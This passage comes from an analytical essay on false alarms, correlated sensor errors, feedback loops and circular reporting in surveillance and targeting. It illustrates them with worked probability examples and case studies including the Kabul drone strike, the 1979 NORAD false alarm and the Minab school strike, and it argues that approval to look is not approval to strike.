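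None of these accounts attributes the aircraft's presence to a cue, and the crews may have had good reasons for being there. But a false cue that sends an aircraft to such a place exposes the crew to the same danger for no benefit. A standing rule could allow software to task satellites near a sensitive border but require a person to approve any cue for an aircraft.

### People watched because of an error

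Photographing a freighter because of a false alarm does little harm to its crew. Following a person with a camera is more intrusive, especially if the same error leads to repeated surveillance.

How often the same ship is wrongly flagged depends on what causes the false alarms. In the 10,000-ship example, the detector wrongly flags about 100 ships a day. If the errors are random and the same ships are there every day, each harmless ship is flagged about once every 100 days. If the detector instead reacts to a fixed feature, such as an unusual hull, it may flag the same 100 ships every day and never the others. The false-alarm rate is 1 percent in both cases, so it doesn't show whether the burden falls repeatedly on the same people.

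CorpWatch's *Drone, Inc*, a critical report on drone surveillance, describes how a mobile phone could cause this kind of error. A phone on a target list switches on, a sensor locates it, and software points the nearest drone's camera at it. The location can be off by several metres, or the SIM card may now belong to somebody else. The analyst watching the video may not know what prompted the cue, and so may assume the person on the screen is the person on the list.

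CorpWatch bases this account partly on a contractor's description of its own system and doesn't document a particular case of mistaken surveillance, but the problem is plausible. If the list links the phone to the wrong person, the system will point the camera at that person whenever they switch the phone on. Ordinary visits to friends could then look like meetings between suspects, and the friends might come under surveillance too.

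Repeated false alerts can also burden a neighbourhood. *The Burden on Communities of Color*, from the campaign site End Police Surveillance, claims that ShotSpotter caused tens of thousands of unfounded police deployments a year in Chicago. The city had 70 dispatches a day, or about 25,600 a year, so the claim implies that most of them turned up nothing. Finding no evidence doesn't prove there was no gunshot, but residents still have to deal with the police who come to look. However, a research summary from the National Institute of Justice, a US government agency, reports no more police enforcement after ShotSpotter alerts than after emergency calls.

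Agencies can reduce repeated errors by recording when a second look clears someone and sharing that record with every organisation that received the original tip. Otherwise, one sensor's owner could clear a person while another keeps watching them. The record should expire, because a phone or ship can change hands. Each cue should also include what triggered it, so that if it was a phone, the analyst knows to check who is using it.

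### Looking where earlier alerts occurred

Software that decides where to look based on past alerts can also learn the wrong lesson from them. The clearest mathematical explanation comes from research on predictive policing, which uses past crime data to decide where to send officers. Ensign, Friedler and colleagues (2017), in *Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing*, imagine one officer who covers two areas, A and B. An urn holds red balls for area A and black balls for area B, in proportion to the incidents recorded in each. Every day, the officer does the following:

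1. Draw a ball at random, note its colour and put it back.
2. Patrol the area that matches the colour.
3. Add another ball of that colour if the patrol discovers a crime.

Let *n* be the number of balls for an area and *λ* the chance that a patrol there discovers a crime. The probability that the next ball added is for area B is:

*n*<sub>B</sub> × *λ*<sub>B</sub> / (*n*<sub>A</sub> × *λ*<sub>A</sub> + *n*<sub>B</sub> × *λ*<sub>B</sub>)

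Suppose a patrol discovers a crime 10 percent of the time in A and 11 percent of the time in B.

| B's current share of the balls | Chance that the next ball added is for B |
|---|---|
| 50% | 52.4% |
| 60% | 62.3% |
| 90% | 90.8% |

The chance is always a little higher than B's current share, so that share tends to grow. Ensign and colleagues prove that the officer eventually patrols only B, although B would get just 52.4 percent of patrols if they were divided in proportion to crime. If the two areas have the same crime rate, the long-run split is random and depends on how many balls of each colour were in the urn at the start, so the officer never learns that the areas are the same.

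A camera that covers two stretches of cable could behave the same way if software aims it according to past alerts. The formula applies even if the alerts are false. If 10 percent of pictures of calm water and 11 percent of pictures of rough water produce false alerts, the camera will eventually photograph only the rough water. *FairSense* (2025) likewise notes that an inaccurate prediction can start the loop in policing by sending more officers to a place, where they then discover more crime.

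The policing software PredPol adapted a model of earthquake aftershocks. *A Primer on Ethics in Mathematics* (2026) quotes an explanation of why the method suits earthquakes better than crime: "you have seismographs everywhere". A radar satellite that covers the whole cable every day is similar, because it records ships wherever they are. The feedback loop can start if earlier alerts determine where the radar is pointed, or if the detector is trained mostly on images from places that have already produced alerts.

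Information from outside the feedback loop helps, but doesn't fully solve the problem. In policing, residents report crimes even where there are no patrols. Ensign and colleagues simulated two parts of Oakland, one of which should have received 56.7 percent of the patrols. When the model used only crimes that police discovered, it sent every patrol to that part. Adding residents' reports reduced the error, but the model still settled on the wrong split.

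Another corrective is to train the software on confirmed results instead of raw alerts, so that a picture of a harmless freighter doesn't count as a success. This is necessary but not enough, because the officer in the urn model records only real crimes and the loop still occurs, since more patrols discover more crime.

The software also has to account for how often each area was observed. Suppose two areas have the same daily crime rate of 10 percent, and over 100 days an officer spends 90 days in one and 10 in the other. On average, the officer discovers nine crimes in the first and one in the second. Ensign and colleagues would discard 90 percent of the first area's records and 10 percent of the second's, which leaves an average of 0.9 for each. With this correction, their simulated patrols moved towards the correct split between areas.

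No correction can recover information about a place that nobody observes, so the agency also needs random checks. In the 10,000-ship example, the software can photograph the 16 highest-scoring alerts each day and use the remaining four pictures for alerts chosen at random from the other 93, much like the audit of rejected cues. Because it photographs only 4 of the 93, it should count each ship of interest it finds among them as about 23 when estimating the total in that group. The agency also needs to set aside some radar time for random checks of parts of the sea with no recent alerts.

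The loop doesn't always occur outside this simple model. *A Comparative Simulation Study of the Fairness and Accuracy of Predictive Policing* (2026) used crime data from Baltimore and found that bias grew in most scenarios, but not when changes in the data shifted police attention to different neighbourhoods. Ensign and colleagues warn that their correction may fail if the recorded crime rates don't reflect the true ones.

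If the 10 and 11 percent figures are for real targets and never change, always photographing the busier stretch is sensible, because 100 pictures would find 11 targets, compared with 10.5 if they were split evenly between the two stretches. But when saboteurs move to the other stretch, the software won't detect the change because it is no longer collecting pictures there.

### When a second look is worth a false alarm

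A detector set to raise fewer false alarms usually also misses more real targets. In a ShotSpotter trial in Durham, North Carolina, 26 percent of confirmed gunshots came to police attention only through the sensors, according to Duke Law's *Evaluation of Durham’s ShotSpotter Installation*. A stricter detector might have missed some of them. The benefit was smaller for the most serious incidents, since emergency callers reported 50 of the 52 and the sensors detected only 26.

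Relying on ships to report their own positions would avoid false radar detections but miss many vessels. According to SeafoodSource, Global Fishing Watch estimates that 72 to 76 percent of the world's industrial fishing vessels do not appear in public tracking data. Routine radar images can reveal these vessels at little extra cost. Nautilus reports that Bergman used such images to find the real locations of tankers broadcasting false ones, then automated the comparison.

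A second look is especially valuable when the alternative is a more expensive or dangerous response. In June 2021, false tracking data showed the British destroyer *HMS Defender* sailing to a Russian naval base in occupied Crimea while it was docked in Odesa, Ukraine. Global Fishing Watch warned that such a track could be used to justify an attack. A live webcam in the port was enough to disprove the track.

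The same reasoning applies to the ships near the cable. Without photographs, a commander who wanted to investigate all 109 alerts would have to send a patrol boat 109 times. Suppose a camera has time to photograph every ship, and confirms 90 percent of the real targets and 5 percent of the harmless ships, as in the earlier example. The commander would send a boat only about 13 times and would miss about one real target. About five of those trips would be to harmless ships the camera had wrongly confirmed.

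## When a second sensor appears to confirm a false alarm

The estimate of five wasted trips assumes that a harmless ship that causes a false alarm on radar is no more likely than any other harmless ship to cause one on camera. In practice it may be much more likely. A drilling platform can look like a large ship both on radar and in a blurred photograph, so the photograph makes everyone more confident without adding much evidence.

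### What a confirmation is worth

Confirmation is independent when the second source's errors do not share a cause with the first's. In the 10,000-ship example, the radar detector raises 9 correct alerts and about 100 false ones. A camera that confirms 90 percent of the correct alerts and 5 percent of the false ones will confirm, on average, 8.1 ships of interest and about 5 harmless ships. A confirmed ship therefore has a 62 percent chance of being of interest, as calculated earlier.

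Now suppose that whatever fooled the radar often fools the camera too, so the camera confirms 50 percent of the false cases:

- Ships of interest confirmed: 9 × 0.9 = 8.1
- Harmless ships confirmed: 100 × 0.5 = 50
- Chance that a confirmed ship is of interest: 8.1 / (8.1 + 50) ≈ 14 percent

The camera recognises real targets equally well in both cases. In both, an officer reading the report would see a radar alert followed by a photograph marked "confirmed".

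The calculation is simpler with odds. Before the photograph, the odds are 9 to 100, or 0.09. A confirmation multiplies them by this ratio:

share of real cases confirmed / share of false cases confirmed

The rate at which a camera confirms real cases, divided by the rate at which it confirms false ones, is 0.9 / 0.05 = 18 for the independent camera and 0.9 / 0.5 = 1.8 for the other. If a camera confirmed real and false cases equally often, the ratio would be 1 and its agreement would not help distinguish them.

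The 5 percent rate of wrong confirmations has to come from harmless ships that the radar wrongly flagged. A manufacturer would naturally test a camera on ordinary traffic, so it is easy to use the wrong figure. The same camera could wrongly confirm 5 percent of ordinary ships and 50 percent of the odd objects that confuse radar.

Even a small overlap in what fools the two sensors greatly increases the number of false confirmations. Suppose the camera wrongly confirms 95 percent of the false alerts caused by certain objects and the usual 5 percent of the rest.

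| Share of false alerts with a shared cause | Harmless ships confirmed | Chance that a confirmed ship is of interest |
|---|---|---|
| None | 5 | 62% |
| 10% | 14 | 37% |
| 25% | about 28 | 23% |
| 50% | 50 | 14% |

Adding a third sensor may not help. In the last row, if another camera with the same weakness also confirmed the ship, the probability would stay at 14 percent. It would rise to about 74 percent if the third confirmation came instead from a signals receiver without that weakness that confirmed 90 percent of real cases and 5 percent of false ones.

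### How sources come to share an error

Two sensors can be misled by the same feature. A drilling platform is large, metallic and surrounded by water, which are roughly the features that both radar and optical ship detectors respond to. A good decoy is designed to mislead both. Machine-learning detectors can also share a weakness because of their training, for example if the same analysts labelled the radar images and the photographs and mistook platforms for ships in both.

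Even when both sensors work properly, a false confirmation can also arise because the person interpreting the second image relies on the tip. If an analyst hears "probable saboteur" before opening a blurred photograph of a ship, a crane on the deck may look like cable-cutting gear. This is confirmation bias, the tendency to interpret evidence to fit what one already believes. Unlike automation bias, it does not require the original belief to come from a machine.

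In circular reporting, one original report returns through several channels and looks like several reports. A navy might tell an ally about the ship near the cable, and the ally might mention a suspicious vessel in its weekly summary. An analyst in the first navy might then count the summary as a second source, although nobody has looked at the ship again. The original radar alert multiplied the odds that the ship was of interest by 90, because the detector flags 90 percent of ships of interest and 1 percent of harmless ones. Counting the summary as another such alert would multiply the odds by 90 again, raising the probability from 8 to 89 percent.

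These errors need different remedies. A sensor that measures something else, such as radio emissions, can expose a weakness that the first two sensors share. An analyst can describe the photograph before learning about the tip, so that the tip doesn't influence the description. To detect circular reporting, someone must trace each report to its origin, which may be difficult when agencies hide their sources from each other.

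### Kabul, 29 August 2021

On 29 August 2021, an American drone fired a missile at a white Toyota Corolla in Kabul and killed 10 civilians, seven of them children. The driver, Zemari Ahmadi, worked for an aid organisation. Three days earlier, a bombing at the city's airport had killed 13 American service members and more than 100 civilians. The official public accounts of the strike describe a chain from tip to cue to attack, though they do not describe any machine learning.

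General Kenneth McKenzie, then head of U.S. Central Command, described that chain in a briefing (U.S. Central Command, 2021). In the 48 hours before the strike, intelligence indicated that planners from ISIS-K, the Afghan branch of Islamic State, were using a particular compound. Several reports also warned that the group would use a white Corolla in its next attack. The compound was the strongest lead, so on the morning of 29 August commanders sent as many as six Reaper drones to watch it.

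At 8:52 a.m. a white Corolla arrived. Two men got out, collected a bag from a third and drove away, and the drones followed. Over the next eight hours, the watchers saw the car pick up another man with a bag and stop at an office, where men unloaded bags and jugs. In the afternoon, men loaded the car with items the watchers took to be explosives. At 4:51 p.m. the car backed into a compound about three kilometres from the airport, and the missile struck two minutes later.

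At about 11:20 a.m., when the men had just unloaded the car, US forces received intelligence that an ISIS-K cell leader in Kabul was dropping off supplies. This seemed to confirm the watchers' suspicions. The report may have come from a separate source, but it was weak evidence about this car because many people in a large city would have been dropping things off at that time.

The original tip was probably right about the compound. McKenzie said that militants launched rockets from there or nearby less than a day later. Lt. Gen. Sami Said, the Air Force inspector general, told reporters he had no reason to question the intelligence. In remarks quoted by the defence publisher Janes, he said the failure was probably in the "correlation of that intelligence to a specific house" and to the car. Said interviewed 29 people, 22 of them directly involved, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine.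 He blamed execution errors, confirmation bias and communication breakdowns, according to Axios' *Pentagon review finds no violation of law in drone strike* (2021).

Confirmation bias could build up over eight hours, as an example with invented numbers shows. Suppose a watcher starts out 8 percent sure that a car belongs to an attacker, then sees five ordinary acts, such as loading a jug. If an aid worker is just as likely as an attacker to do each of them, the probability should stay at 8 percent. If the watcher assumes that an attacker is three times as likely as an aid worker to do each one, the five acts multiply the odds by 3⁵, or 243, and the probability reaches 96 percent.

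None of the drones' cameras could see inside a jug, so six drones were no better than one at telling explosives from water. After the missile hit, the strike team saw a large fireball and thought a second explosion had occurred, which would have suggested explosives in the car. Later analysis found that the most likely cause was a propane tank behind the car.

It is harder to tell whether circular reporting contributed. McKenzie said in the 36 hours before the strike, leaders received more than 60 pieces of intelligence about imminent threats, some corroborating each other and some conflicting. These could have come from dozens of sources or only a few. According to The Intercept (2021), Said did not share the specific intelligence, and his full report is classified.

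Said called the strike "very unique" and warned against drawing conclusions about other drone strikes. Just Security's *Reexamining the Fundamentals of the Drone Program After the Kabul Strike* argues that his account raises doubts about the methods behind the whole drone programme. Said seems to draw the lesson too narrowly, because the strike was unusual in its urgency but not in sending a camera after a vague tip and then interpreting ordinary behaviour. Janes reports that his own recommendations include procedures to reduce confirmation bias in urgent strikes in cities.

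### NORAD, 9 November 1979

A check against other sensors worked much better in 1979. On 9 November, computers at the North American Aerospace Defense Command (NORAD), which watches for air and missile attacks on the United States and Canada, indicated a large Soviet missile attack. The same faulty data reached several command posts. This was a form of circular reporting, so if officers at those posts had compared screens, the attack would only have seemed more certain.

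According to the Union of Concerned Scientists, American missile crews went on the highest alert, bomber crews boarded their planes and the president's airborne command post took off without him. After six minutes, satellite data had not confirmed any incoming missiles, and leaders decided against retaliation.

The satellites were a useful check because they detected launches directly, while the fault was in the computers that processed and displayed warnings. The lack of a detection was also evidence against a large attack, because the satellites were unlikely to miss all of its many launches. Suppose leaders had thought an attack was as likely as not, and the satellites had a 1 percent chance of missing a real attack and a 99 percent chance of showing nothing if there was none. The lack of a detection would then have reduced the probability of an attack from 50 percent to 1 percent. The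 lack of a detection by a poor sensor is much weaker evidence, as with the steeply tilted camera that missed whales in the Delft simulation.

Accounts of the cause differ. The Union of Concerned Scientists repeats the common story that a technician loaded a training tape by mistake. The National Security Archive, a research group that publishes declassified documents, calls this a distortion and says the problem was software simulating a Soviet attack. GAO found that test data had accidentally entered the live warning system.

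NORAD's commander, Hartinger (1980), wrote to the Air Force's chief of staff that four months of official investigation had not reproduced the exact failure in a device called the Message Generator Recorder. He left open whether a person, a computer or both had caused it. NORAD introduced safeguards anyway, and he listed a separate test facility as a major action still to come.

The check did not prevent all the consequences. Soviet leaders complained to Washington about the "extreme danger" of false warnings, according to the National Security Archive's *The 3 A.M. Phone Call*. Harold Brown, the US defence secretary, told President Carter that false warnings were virtually inevitable but that "human safeguards" would control them. Those safeguards were useful in 1979 because people could check something besides the computer's output. In *Report on Recent False Alerts from the Nation’s Missile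 Attack Warning System*, Senators Hart and Goldwater investigated two more false warnings that occurred the following June.

### Three objects over North America

On 4 February 2023, an American fighter shot down a Chinese surveillance balloon off South Carolina. American fighters then shot down smaller objects off northern Alaska on 10 February, over Canada's Yukon on 11 February and over Lake Huron on 12 February. These smaller objects were real, but nobody could say what they were.

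General Glen VanHerck, NORAD's commander at the time, told reporters that radar operators normally filter out slow-moving objects to avoid clutter. The filters use speed limits called velocity gates. A radar set to filter out everything slower than 100 knots, for example, would show most aircraft but not a balloon drifting at 40 knots. After the Chinese balloon crossed the country, NORAD adjusted some of the gates so that the radars would show smaller, slower objects.

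The change could have produced more detections even if the number of objects in the sky had not risen. Melissa Dalton, a Pentagon official, said closer scrutiny might partly explain the increase. Before the change, the radars may have been filtering out similar objects for years, and the public record does not show how many. Without that number, nobody outside the military can estimate what share of such detections are harmless.

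NORAD sent fighters to inspect the objects the radars had found, so the pilots acted as a second sensor. They confirmed that the objects existed but could not identify them. In the UK doctrine note's terms, the radar and the pilots agreed on detection, but this was not evidence of the objects' identity.

A failed search was not reliable evidence either. On 11 February, a fighter investigated a radar anomaly over Montana and found no matching object. The next day, officials said the object over Lake Huron was probably the one the radar had detected. A fast jet can easily miss a small, slowly drifting object, so the fighter's failure to find one was much weaker evidence of a false alarm than the satellites' failure to detect anything in 1979.

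Officials said the objects could endanger civilian aircraft and might have been collecting intelligence. On 16 February, President Biden said intelligence agencies thought all three were most likely balloons belonging to companies, hobbyists or researchers, and had found no link to China's balloon programme. Officials ended the main searches soon afterwards without announcing that they had recovered debris. An Illinois hobby club had lost contact with a small balloon near the Yukon at about the right time, but no official confirmed that it was the one shot down. Officials attributed the extra detections to radar settings and closer scrutiny, and did not mention machine learning.

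### The school at Minab

On 28 February 2026, two American Tomahawk missiles hit an elementary school in Minab, Iran, killing more than 150 people, including at least 123 children. This is the best-documented recent case of a mistaken strike involving AI-supported targeting. The fullest account is the Los Angeles Times' *Inside the U.S. ‘kill chain’ that destroyed an Iranian school* (2026), a Bloomberg investigation that draws on unnamed officials involved in the Pentagon's inquiry. The Pentagon has not released its report.

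The targeting of the school began with an old database record. The school's land had once belonged to a naval compound of Iran's Revolutionary Guard. According to preliminary findings reported by The New York Times (2026), the Defense Intelligence Agency still labelled the building as a military target, and officers at U.S. Central Command used this outdated data to create the strike coordinates. Staff entered the site into Maven, the AI-enabled targeting system, along with other potential targets, and the site emerged as a recommended target for the first day. This was not cross-cueing, because no published account describes one sensor's detection pointing another at the school.

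By then the old label had appeared in an agency's database, in a set of coordinates and on a recommended list. That could look like three checks, but each repeated the same information. An analyst had noticed changes at the site in 2019 but recorded them in a system not connected to the main targeting database.

A recent satellite picture could have been a genuine second source. Officers are supposed to check old records against newer imagery, and commercial images from 2018 show painted walls and play markings. NDTV's *An AI 'Kill Chain' Was Behind US Strikes On Iranian School* cites a June New York Times report that targeting officials used seven-year-old imagery that did not show the school. But an image from about 2019 should have shown the same changes as the commercial ones. It may have been older than reported, or nobody may have recognised what it showed.

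The evidence on whether AI contributed to the error is mixed. In March, officials told The New York Times that new technology was unlikely to have caused it. By September, officials involved in the inquiry were telling Bloomberg that some Central Command staff had relied too much on Maven and expected it to flag stale information. These accounts are compatible, because people, not Maven, had created the false label, but some of them may have been less careful because they thought Maven would catch it. Palantir, which makes Maven, says that it is not responsible for the underlying data and that there is no evidence its software was at fault. According to a person familiar with the matter, the company has since added a function that looks for inconsistencies in the intelligence behind a target.

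A similar failure happened without machine learning in 1999, when American aircraft bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade and killed three people. According to The New York Times, the CIA had mistaken the building for the headquarters of a Yugoslav arms agency, and military planners assumed that the CIA had verified the target.

The Pentagon now expects software to do more of this checking. Its targeting doctrine, approved in April 2026, suggests that AI could "compare collected target data from multiple platforms" to corroborate it, according to The Straits Times' *Pentagon sees broader role for AI in setting military targets*. Such comparisons could catch real contradictions, but at Minab the database record and the coordinates would have matched because one came from the other. The software would need a record of where each item came from to detect this. Some targeting experts suggest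 an automatic check against public maps, which might have been more useful because it would have brought in outside information.

### Why approval to look is not approval to strike

Approval to look should never count as approval to strike. An officer can reasonably send a camera after a ship that has an 8 percent chance of being of interest, because a mistake usually wastes only one picture. Approving the camera does not settle whether a 62 percent chance would be enough to attack. If the approval carried over to every ship the camera confirmed, about 5 of every 13 strikes would hit harmless ships. With the 50 percent rate of shared errors, about 50 of every 58 would.

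In a strike decision, the officer also has to avoid counting the radar alert twice, because the 62 percent already includes it. If the officer attributes that figure to the photograph alone and then adds the radar alert as further support, the ship will look much more suspicious than the evidence justifies.

The case for speed is that a target may escape or attack while people deliberate, which is a serious argument when a missile launcher is about to fire. The Pentagon's Agent Network, announced in June 2026, is supposed to turn intelligence into options for commanders within seconds, according to Edwards (2026) in *Pentagon Launches ‘Agent Network’ to Advance AI-Enabled Battle Management*. According to the April doctrine, future wars may even require completely autonomous systems. But critics warned at a September hearing in Washington that AI targeting may outpace people's ability to authenticate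 targets, as Oliverio reported in *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn* (2026).

The need for speed justifies preparing the strike decision early, but it does not justify skipping it. While the camera is on its way, staff can check for civilians, look for evidence against the tip and contact whoever has authority over the weapon. In 1979, bomber crews boarded their planes while others waited for satellite data, but boarding did not authorise an attack. A commander may also need to approve a rule in advance for firing at incoming missiles. Such a rule is standing approval to use force, so it needs its own conditions and evidence, which permission to point a sensor does not provide.

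Both strikes on civilians left enough time for an independent check. McKenzie said the one in Kabul was "not a rushed strike", although he also said his forces lacked the time to study the occupants' normal routine. The drones followed the Corolla for eight hours, so a second team could have watched the footage without knowing what the first team suspected.

At Minab, the school had been walled off from the base for years. The pressure came from a plan that hit more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours. If checking a recent image of each target took half an hour, checking them all would have taken about 500 hours of work, or five hours for 100 analysts. Some targets would have needed longer, but The New York Times reports that the two intelligence agencies involved have dozens or even hundreds of analysts at the military's combatant commands, so the task does not seem impossible. United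 Nations investigators concluded that the United States had failed to do everything feasible to verify the target.

A harder objection is that a fresh decision can become a formality. Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's AI chief, promises that Agent Network will keep "human judgment at the center of every targeting decision", according to MeriTalk's *DOD Launches Agent Network for AI-Enabled Battle Management*. But if a second officer sees the same tip, picture and summary as the first, a second signature adds little except delay. Several groups of people handled the Minab target without correcting its label. The second decision therefore needs separate evidence, such as:

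- a source whose errors do not share a cause with the errors behind the tip
- a description of the new image by someone who has not heard the tip
- the origin and date of every report that appears to support the strike
- the results of a deliberate search for civilians and for an innocent explanation

Sometimes no independent source will be available in time. The commander may then have to decide on weaker evidence, especially in self-defence, but should know that it is weaker. For the ship near the cable, there is usually time to send a patrol boat, whose crew can board the ship and look for cable-cutting gear.
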